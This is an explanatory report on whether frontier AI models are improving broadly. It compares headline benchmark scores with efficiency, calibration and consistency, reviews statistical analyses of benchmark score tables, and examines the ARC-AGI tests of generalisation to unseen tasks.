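# Are frontier AI models improving broadly? Benchmark scores compared with efficiency, calibration and robustness across domains

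## What is being compared, and the rival explanations

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time. Their developers describe each new model mainly by its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for marking the answers. By 2026, some of these scores were close to the maximum. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on 544 much simpler questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. GPT-6 Astra got 3.2% of these wrong on a single try, slightly more than the 2.4% error rate implied by its FrontierMath score.

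The contrast is a little unfair to the model, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed, and people working without tools missed about 9% of the ones they tried. It is still strange that most wrong answers across the 18 models in the study came from misreading pictures, since the human volunteers found reading them the easiest part.

Developers usually report one headline score per benchmark, which is the model's accuracy from one try at each question. That score depends on the test setup as well as on the model. The news site EconoTimes (2026) describes an extreme case in which GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The foundation that runs the benchmark recorded 62.7% with its standard scaffold (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns) and 99.9%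 with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. OpenAI advertised the higher figure and explained in a footnote that its setup changed two settings to match real-world use.

Several studies report that efficiency, calibration and steadiness have improved less than headline scores. Efficiency is the amount of resources a model uses to get a result. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Steadiness covers three measurements. Outcome consistency is the degree to which repeated tries at the same task all succeed or all fail. Robustness is how well performance holds when wording, tools or data formats change but the task does not. Domain robustness is how evenly performance holds across subject areas and kinds of task.

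It is hard to show that one quality has improved less than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each one-unit step would stand for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same difference in temperature. In Kelly and colleagues' results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trails OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries, but by 29.4 points when a model must answer four related questions correctly four times each, even though the models and answers are the same in both comparisons. A steeper line for accuracy than for calibration therefore proves little about which is improving faster. It is safer to compare each quality with its own past level and ask whether it is improving at all.

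### Three senses of efficiency

One sense of efficiency is the amount of money or the number of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, used per solved task. Token efficiency is how little text, including hidden reasoning, a model generates for a task it can solve. The two measures can give different results. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, found that on coding tasks the model used a third of the tokens of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token, so the total cost was about the same. On the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, both models reached 61, but the price rise outweighed the saving in tokens, so efficiency declined in money terms even though it improved in tokens.

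The cost of reaching a fixed score is a separate question, because a cheaper model may reach the same score later. About eleven weeks after that test, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The cost of using the best model can rise with each release while the cost of matching earlier performance falls, so a study of one trend does not contradict a study of the other. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also claims better results on demanding tasks from fewer output tokens. Independent measurements are consistent with that claim, since most of the scores that no rival equals with fewer output tokens come from OpenAI's models.

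Efficiency can also mean how much experience a learner needs before it can do something new. ARC-AGI-3 estimates this by counting the actions a player takes while working out an unfamiliar puzzle. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quotes, reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for action efficiency on 96% of levels, and calls this a step change in how efficiently a model learns. This is direct evidence against a lag in this kind of efficiency. But the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% makes it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

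### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for these measures. Calibration error is computed by sorting a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and finding the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence in each answer and the outcome, counted as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Zero is perfect on both measures, but the paper subtracts each from 1 so that higher is better in its results.

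Discrimination is how reliably a model gives higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. The score is the share of all possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence. A tie usually counts as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A assigns every answer a 70% probability of being correct. Model B assigns 90% to the seven right answers and 50% to the three wrong ones. Model C assigns 100% to every answer.

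| Model | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 0.22 | 0.082 | 1 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated because it gives every answer 70% confidence and 70% of its answers are right. But its confidence does not help a user decide which answers to check, since all 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are ties. Model B is poorly calibrated, yet its user can find every error by checking the answers marked 50%. Once this pattern is known, relabeling can correct B's confidence values, but it cannot make A's separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects both calibration and this ability to separate answers, and here it is better for B. An improvement in calibration alone may therefore leave the user no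 better able to spot mistakes.

Abstention means acting on low confidence by declining to answer instead of guessing. A model with good discrimination could abstain on questions it is likely to get wrong, but whether it does also depends on how its developer trained it. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess at factual questions when they do not know the answer, and found rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

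### Repeated tries and altered conditions

The solve rate is the share of repeated tries at a task that succeed. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With a solve rate of 50% and independent tries, pass@4 is about 94% and pass^4 is about 6%. Pass@k suits work in which someone can check the results and keep a good one. It is also close to reach, the share of tasks a model can solve at all, given repeated tries and a large budget. Pass^k suits unattended work, where no one catches the failures.

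Kelly and colleagues estimated both pass@4 and pass^4 from six tries at each question, using every possible draw of four tries from the six. If five tries succeeded and one failed, every draw contains a success, so pass@4 is 100%. Only 5 of the 15 possible draws leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 33%.

Small error rates compound. A model that succeeds 98% of the time has about a 72% chance (0.98^16) of succeeding sixteen times in a row, if its failures are independent. The same calculation applies to a sixteen-step task in which any error causes failure. This is one reason for interest in a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

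Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a model always fails two of a hundred questions and never fails the rest, its headline score is 98%, and so is its chance of sixteen straight successes on a question picked at random, because all its failures are on the same two questions. Real models fall somewhere between this case and full independence. GPT-6 Astra's single-try accuracy of 96.8% would imply about a 59% chance of sixteen straight successes if the tries were independent, but Kelly and colleagues measured 83.4% for four tries at each of four related questions. On average across their models, roughly half of the shortfall from 100% came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. The two groups call for different remedies, because the model lacks something it needs for the first group, whereas it can answer the second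 but does not do so every time.

Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency score measures whether a model gets the same result each time it tries a task, right or wrong. For each task they double the solve rate, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over tasks. Five successes or five failures in five tries give 1, while four successes give 0.36. A model that fails every time can therefore be perfectly consistent, so the score means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Their robustness score is accuracy under altered conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the tasks lowers accuracy from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.9.

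Pass^k can never exceed the headline score from the same tries, so a gap between them at one point in time is not evidence of stagnation. Stagnation would have to show up across successive releases.

### Four explanations for a lag

When accuracy has improved more than another quality, one possible explanation is that a single general ability is rising and the other qualities follow later. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the general capability factor, which is the statistical dimension that explains the most variation between models, accounts for about half of the variance in scores. A model with more of this ability might in time make fewer slips, waste less text and judge its own answers better. If so, the lagging qualities should catch up without special effort, even in subjects that no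 developer has paid attention to.

Alternatively, developers may be improving models one domain at a time, with separate data and training for each. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, in contrast to a "deep" one with a single underlying ability, and notes that benchmark scores look similar in both. There are some signs that gains are uneven. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored only 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. GPT-6.2 Astra then gained five points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and none on its index of coding agents. If gains are specific to each domain, performance on an unusual task that no model has been trained for should barely change as general scores rise.

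A third explanation is that contamination inflates benchmark scores. If a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them, the model can repeat answers it could not have worked out. Scores should then fall sharply on new questions of the same kind, and accuracy's apparent lead over other qualities should shrink. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but 39% on a version the company built from flaws of the preceding three months. The recent flaws may simply be harder. GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 78.5% to 5.5%, so the newer model's lead grew from 21.5 to 33.5 percentage points.

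Faulty questions are a less straightforward kind of error. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% across nine well-known benchmarks, but its chart labels the quantity "Precision@50", which would normally mean the share of faulty items among the fifty most suspicious. The share in a whole test could be much lower. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper behind a benchmark of very hard academic questions, itself cites an estimate that about 30% of the benchmark's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. Wrong answer keys usually lower scores. They can also make calibration seem to lag when it doesn't, since a model that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 faulty tasks out of 50 from a customer-service benchmark, measured calibration improved markedly.

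The last explanation is that developers have an incentive to improve what buyers and rivals measure, so they put off work on other qualities. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and safety had advanced noticeably across model generations while consistency and discrimination had improved little, a pattern they read as "suggesting intentional optimization during training". If this explanation is right, a neglected quality should start to improve soon after a prominent benchmark begins to report it, and faster than qualities that nobody publishes. If the gains came instead from a general ability that improves every quality, there would be no such change after the benchmark appeared. The test is imperfect because researchers may choose to measure a quality just when developers are already working on it.

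The four explanations are compatible. General ability could be rising while developers spend extra on improving coding, old test questions inflate some scores, and consistency lags until a benchmark that customers care about measures it. The mix of explanations may also differ from one quality to another, so a finding about calibration may not apply to token use or to consistency across repeated runs.

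## Statistical analysis of benchmark score tables

Benchmark results form a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If one general ability drives progress, a model that does well on one benchmark should do well on most of the others, and a single number per model should reproduce most of the table. Several groups of researchers have found that it does. The implications for AI progress are less clear, because newer models outscore older ones on almost every benchmark, and any two skills that improve over the same years will look related in such a table, whether or not they are.

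### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known single number is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI publishes. It deals with a practical problem. GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 is clearly the better model, and two recent models may both get nearly full marks on an older test. No single benchmark can therefore cover a long stretch of AI history. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

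predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. With a slope of 2, a model only one unit above it should score 88%. The curve is S-shaped (logistic) and flattens near 0% and 100%, where a large difference in capability makes little difference to the score.

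Ho and colleagues fitted the index to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the table was empty. They started every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusted these values to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a penalty on extreme values. The fit can compare two models that share no benchmark if other models' scores connect them. For example, if model B beat model A on an easy benchmark and model C beat B on a hard one, the fit can compare A with C.

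The formula does not fix the scale's zero point or unit. For example, adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It rates only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it. That depends on the assumed curve, because a curve of another shape would leave the models in much the same order but space them differently.

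Ho and colleagues predicted benchmark scores using a single number for each model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their predictions accounted for 81% of the variance on average, though the fit had already used those same scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google have aimed at different things.

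On their scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But the formula assumes each model has a single ability, so a steady rise in the index cannot show that models have only one.

The index also has versions for single domains, such as mathematics and software. GPT-6 Astra's score of 170 in mathematics means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general index of 170. Readers can use the domain versions to see whether a model is unusually strong in mathematics compared with its rivals, but not whether AI models as a group have advanced further in mathematics than in software, because Epoch AI scales every domain index to the level of the general one.

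### Principal components of the scores

Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that explains the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The method does not assume a single ability. If the benchmarks had little in common, the variation would be spread over many of these components.

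Epoch AI ran this analysis on the data behind its index and found that the first component, the general capability factor, explained half of the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 to 0.30 on the twelve benchmarks that mattered most, so it is close to a plain average. Epoch then compared the components with those from random numbers in a table of the same shape. The first was much larger than the random ones, the second was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce.

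The second component gives positive weight to benchmarks of long computer tasks, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35). It gives negative weight to a video test (−0.35), a test of visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". The pattern fits Anthropic's known emphasis on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software over many steps.

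A borderline component deserves extra caution here because Epoch filled the gaps in its table using scores from the five most similar models. This probably strengthens patterns that groups of models already share, and it may hide differences that only the missing scores would have shown.

Other analyses found a larger first dimension. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance across 591 models. They interpreted this factor as achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and skill, and found little sign of the ability to handle new kinds of problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the figure at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks.

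These percentages are not directly comparable. The first component's share is at least one divided by the number of benchmarks, so its minimum is 25% in a table with four benchmarks and 2.5% in a table with forty. The percentages also come from different methods. Factor analysis separates the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to each one, whereas principal component analysis mixes the two. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that this mixing ties the estimated capabilities too closely to the benchmarks in the table, so that the estimates carry over poorly to new benchmarks.

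### The "deep" and "contingent" worlds

Epoch AI describes two worlds, either of which can produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, developers can only raise a single underlying ability, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, work that improves one ability does nothing for the others, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things, so all the scores rise.

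Score tables look alike whether models have a general ability or learn each ability separately, because the tables record results and not the work behind them. Suppose every ability needs its own data and training. A rich developer with a recent model will still have paid for more data and training for every ability than a poor developer had two years earlier, so its model will lead in nearly every column. The first component would then measure something like the total effort behind a model, but would still look like general ability.

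AI history has examples of both narrow and broad ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks without being trained separately for them.

Epoch counts the Claudiness component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not by itself produce outstanding mathematical ability. Developers' heavy spending on industry-specific training material may be stronger evidence, although such training could still transfer well to other tasks. Neither argument rules out a mixture, in which some improvements spread widely and others stay limited to the areas developers targeted.

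The difference matters for forecasts. In the contingent world, Epoch writes, every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark "must be paid for", so capabilities can keep rising broadly only while revenue and investment cover the expense. To tell the two worlds apart, Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks that their training did not cover.

### Release date as a common cause

Even the evidence that benchmarks move together is weaker than it looks. For each pair of benchmarks, Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the models in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. For pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, it was 0.79, and for pairs from different categories 0.68. (Epoch's notes on its method give the last two figures the other way round, but that order would contradict its own conclusion that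 correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.)

Epoch warns that the figures depend on which models took each test, so the small difference between 0.68 and 0.79 may not mean that subject matter has little effect. One set of results in the comparison runs from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Another covers only models from December 2024 onwards, and benchmarks may well rank those models in different orders.

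Two unrelated skills can correlate strongly across models if both improve with release date. Suppose each model's score in a skill is the sum of a part that depends on release date, which is the same for both skills, and an independent part specific to that skill. Across many years of models, let the shared part have variance 4 and each independent part variance 1. The scores in each skill then have variance 5, of which 4 is shared, so the two skills correlate at 4/5 = 0.8. If both columns are standardized, the first principal component explains (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90% of the variance. The table therefore appears to contain a very strong general ability, even though the example assumes none.

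If we include only models released within a few months of each other, the shared part might have a variance of 0.25. Without any change in the skills, the correlation would then drop to 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and the first component's share to 60%, not far above the 50% minimum for two columns.

A weak first component in a narrow group of models does not prove that general ability is absent or fading, because the models may be too similar for differences in it to show. The correlations in the example would again be 0.8 and 0.2 if a real general ability took the place of release date and varied a lot across many years of models but little among close contemporaries.

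Both of these points affect how to interpret Krakauer's results. Krakauer grouped models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using the same four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, mathematics at two levels and short programming tasks.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
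| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall from 92% to 64% as general ability splintering after developers began to build models that reason at length before answering. The 64% figure is very weak evidence for this because it comes from only four models. Four models can differ from one another in at most three independent ways, so the first component would explain at least a third of the variance even if the four benchmarks were uncorrelated, and chance would usually raise that share. Krakauer acknowledges that the data cannot support a statistical test for this period. When the analysis instead adds models one by one to a growing pool, the first component explains more than 90% of the variance throughout and ends at 93%.

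On five benchmarks, the share fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, which include seven models each. This decline is better supported. Krakauer argues that release date cannot explain it, since each period is short, and concludes that the models really had grown less alike. That is possible, but the later models may also have been closer to each other in general ability, which would lower the share as just described. Scores near the maximum also lower it, because the remaining differences between models are small and due more to chance.

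Krakauer also removed the first component, after which seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models gain in one skill at the expense of another, but the average can be explained without such a trade-off. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in the first component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to about zero. A model that is above its own average on some benchmarks has to be below it on others. For five benchmarks with equal remaining variance, that alone produces an average correlation of −0.25. The grouping of the benchmarks is more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), as did school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

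A more direct approach is to remove the trend and measure the correlation that remains. For each benchmark, Krakauer fitted a straight line of score against release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. A model that scores above the trend for its release date on one benchmark therefore tends to do so on the others too.

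Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the same correction to newer models, using scores that Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026 for 96 configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on twelve benchmarks. The general factor's share of the benchmarks' common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this 14.9-point drop is wide, ranging from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With only one entry per model, the drop was 24.1 points.

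| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the first dimension | Share without the date trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | – |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | – |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% (of common variance) | 59.6% |

Correcting for date also removes real progress, some of which may be general, because later models have better data, better algorithms and more training, as Zhu points out. The corrected figures therefore show only whether models of the same age differ along one dimension or several. Zhu also reports that when Kearns removed the effect of model size from the scores on another leaderboard, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Size and date thus each explain only part of the correlation.

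Zhu added a test that does not depend on percentages of variance. Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either a plain average or three separate factors. On four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. This gain is small but unlikely to be chance, and it also appeared on seven of the eight other benchmarks. It disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods, though these were less accurate overall. A single number therefore captures most, but probably not all, of the differences between current models.

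### An index with four abilities

Including human scores makes the case for more than one dimension much stronger. Average people score about 77% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI, the predecessor of the interactive ARC-AGI-3. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, highly skilled people from outside the relevant field score 22%, slightly below random guessing. Many models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of people and models can fit both tests.

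A Bayesian version of the Epoch index from September 2026 gives every test-taker four abilities, which each benchmark weights differently. A test-taker scores above the midpoint only if the weighted sum of its abilities exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. The method produces a range of plausible values for each ability instead of one best estimate. The test-takers include nine human tiers, from average people to committees of experts and top performers.

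The four abilities have no names in advance. The researchers labelled them after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each one, and then compared the best models with the human tiers:

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, visual physics | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every human tier |
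| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | Older, mostly saturated tests | Unknown, as no frontier model has taken the defining tests |

By human standards, this ability is very uneven. The lead in science is also due in large part to breadth of recall, since even specialists with doctorates score only 43% on one of the chemistry tests that define the axis.

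Only 6% of the table is filled in, with an average of about six scores per test-taker, which is too little data to settle the details. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced two different sets of axes, so the researchers had to add two assumptions. The first requires, for example, that domain experts do at least as well as skilled generalists on every axis. The second favors placing each new release in a model family above the one before it, although strong contrary data can override this.

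With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same axes, but four still placed the human tiers differently, mainly on agentic capabilities. In those four, the best models remain below the average person in fluid intelligence, and the predicted dates for models to overtake the various tiers shift by months or years. The two groups of runs fit the scores equally well.

The second assumption, that every release will improve on its predecessor, is the more serious problem for the question of broad progress. A method that assumes this cannot provide independent evidence that releases improve on every axis, especially when a recent model has few scores of its own. The four-axis index predicts left-out scores far better than a one-axis version, but that comparison includes people and the puzzles that suit them. Some of the advantage must come from the difference between people and models, so it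 does not show that models differ from each other in four ways.

### Rating the questions with ADeLe

Correlations only capture differences between models, however many axes are added. The ADeLe Team, who have developed an alternative method, point out that factor analysis will not find an ability that most models of a generation share, or one that most of them lack, because it explains none of the variation between them. If every model learned to plan a week's work equally well, the gain would be enormous, but no new factor would appear. Different studies have found one, two or three underlying abilities, which the team attributes partly to changing sets of models and narrow sets of benchmarks.

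*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), a method that starts from the benchmark questions. It defines 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each has a written guide with levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of these its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

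A model's ability on one scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. To estimate it, Zhou and colleagues group questions by their level on that scale and leave out any with a higher level on another scale, so that a failure is less likely to have a different cause. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, got 62% of the natural-science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. If the test contained many more copies of the level-5 questions, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. The estimate also does not depend on how other models perform.

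A scale of this kind is well suited to comparing a model's separate abilities with those of its predecessors. The 15 models that Zhou and colleagues tested had not improved evenly. Ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1, were clearly better at logic and quantities, at picking out relevant information and, more surprisingly, at questions about other people's beliefs, though only about 300 questions tested this last ability. One change in training therefore improved several abilities at once, while others still depended largely on size, so the results do not fully match either the deep world or the contingent one.

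The ratings also show that benchmark scores correlate partly because many benchmarks require skills that their names don't indicate. For example, a civil service examination that supposedly measures logical reasoning also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales. If two tests draw on some of the same skills, their scores will rise together even when the skills are independent. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson raised this objection to the idea of general intelligence in people in 1916, and Krakauer lists it among the standing challenges to that idea.

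Zhou and colleagues tested the ratings by using them to predict which questions a model would get right. They scored the predictions on the same scale as discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. The average was 0.84 on questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks the predictor had not seen, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Predicting from a model's overall accuracy would score 0.5, because every question would get the same forecast. The drop on new benchmarks was largest for reasoning models. The ADeLe battery has few questions hard enough to test these models, covers only text, and has no results for models later than early 2025, so it does not yet show whether the abilities of 2026 models are rising evenly.

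### Breadth across subjects and across qualities

Correlations between benchmark scores provide limited evidence about breadth. Models that are ahead in one subject tend to be ahead in others, though less so among models of similar age. This is evidence against progress being confined to a few subjects, or each developer excelling in one field and standing still elsewhere. But correlations cannot show whether work on one subject caused the gain in another. More scores of the same kind would not settle that question, which requires testing models on a task that no developer has prepared for.

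The tables also contain almost no information about efficiency, calibration or steadiness, because nearly every column is a headline score. A first component that explained 90% of the variance would be compatible with no improvement in any of the three. The nearest exception is a knowledge test in Zhu's data that penalises wrong answers, so a model scores better by abstaining than by guessing badly. When Zhu removed the date trend and split the scores into three factors, this test grouped with agentic work (a weight of 0.69) rather than academic knowledge (0.12). The split is exploratory, and the standard statistical criteria favoured a single factor, but it hints that answering correctly and abstaining when appropriate may improve separately. Adding columns for calibration or pass^k to the same tables would be an easy way to test this.

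## Tests of whether scores carry over to unseen tasks

Testing models on a task that no developer has prepared for should help distinguish Epoch AI's "deep" world from its "contingent" one. In the deep world, the strongest models should do well on a new kind of test soon after it appears, while in the contingent world even they should start near zero and improve only after developers train them for that kind of task.

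Low initial scores on a new test are weak evidence that models lack a general ability, because designers usually pick tasks that current models fail. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the best-known tests of this sort, describes its method as looking for tasks that are fairly easy for people but hard or impossible for AI (ARC Prize, 2025).

A fast rise in scores afterwards can also have several explanations. Developers may have trained on thousands of similar tasks, which might help with little else. A general ability may have improved just enough to make the tasks solvable, or someone may have found a better scaffold for models that already had the ability. It helps to know how long developers had to prepare, how far the hidden test tasks differ from the published examples, and whether scores on unrelated tests improved at the same time.

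### The ARC-AGI series

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions don't help. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but combines several rules in a puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the newest version, reports that people spend about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

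ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid. The games have no stated rules or goal, so the player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

| Version | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (winner of the 2020 contest) | 53.5% (best 2024 contest entry) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 0.0% (Claude 3.7), 1.3% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 91.25% (best contest entry, December 2026) |
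| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.1% to 0.5% (four frontier models) | 81.2% with the standard scaffold, 100% with a developer's own (December 2026) |

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed low for about five years. During most of that time, developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text, which raised scores on many other benchmarks but barely raised them on this one. The foundation reports that models without extra reasoning at answer time still did poorly on it in March 2026. Scores rose with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. The earlier gains on other benchmarks were therefore less general than they looked, while longer reasoning helped models solve puzzles that a larger model alone could not.

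Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was much faster. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* lists launch scores close to zero. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that by November 2025 the best contest entry had reached 24% on hidden puzzles, at $0.20 each. A month later the startup Poetiq got 75% on the public puzzles using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for under $8 each. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) gives a sceptical reading of this progress in its title.

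The latest contest results, which the foundation released on December 4, 2026, support part of that reading. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and that three other teams also passed 85%. These systems run offline on limited hardware, so the result is a large gain in efficiency over the previous year's 24%. But their makers built them for the contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It combined an open model, compressed to fit four graphics cards, with separate agents that wrote and tested programs for each puzzle and another agent that revised their answers. Frieder concludes that high scores came from combining many such choices. Such scores therefore measure the engineers' preparation as well as the model.

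Developers of general-purpose models may have prepared too. The foundation believes frontier models have seen an enormous number of ARC-like puzzles in training, whether or not their developers intended it. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, most hidden ones would resemble something in the training data, even if none had leaked.

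As evidence, the foundation cites the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which matched the digits 3 and 6 to green and magenta. ARC assigns those colours to those digits, but the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor the benchmark. The model had clearly learned from ARC material, but it could have learned the colours from ordinary web pages about ARC, so this does not show that Google generated puzzles in bulk.

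### How quickly ARC-AGI-3 fell

The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to make this kind of preparation less useful. It published only 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for its contest. The private games are harder and deliberately use different mechanics. In ARC-AGI-2, the designers matched the public and private puzzles so that scores would be comparable, which also made practice on one set good preparation for the other.

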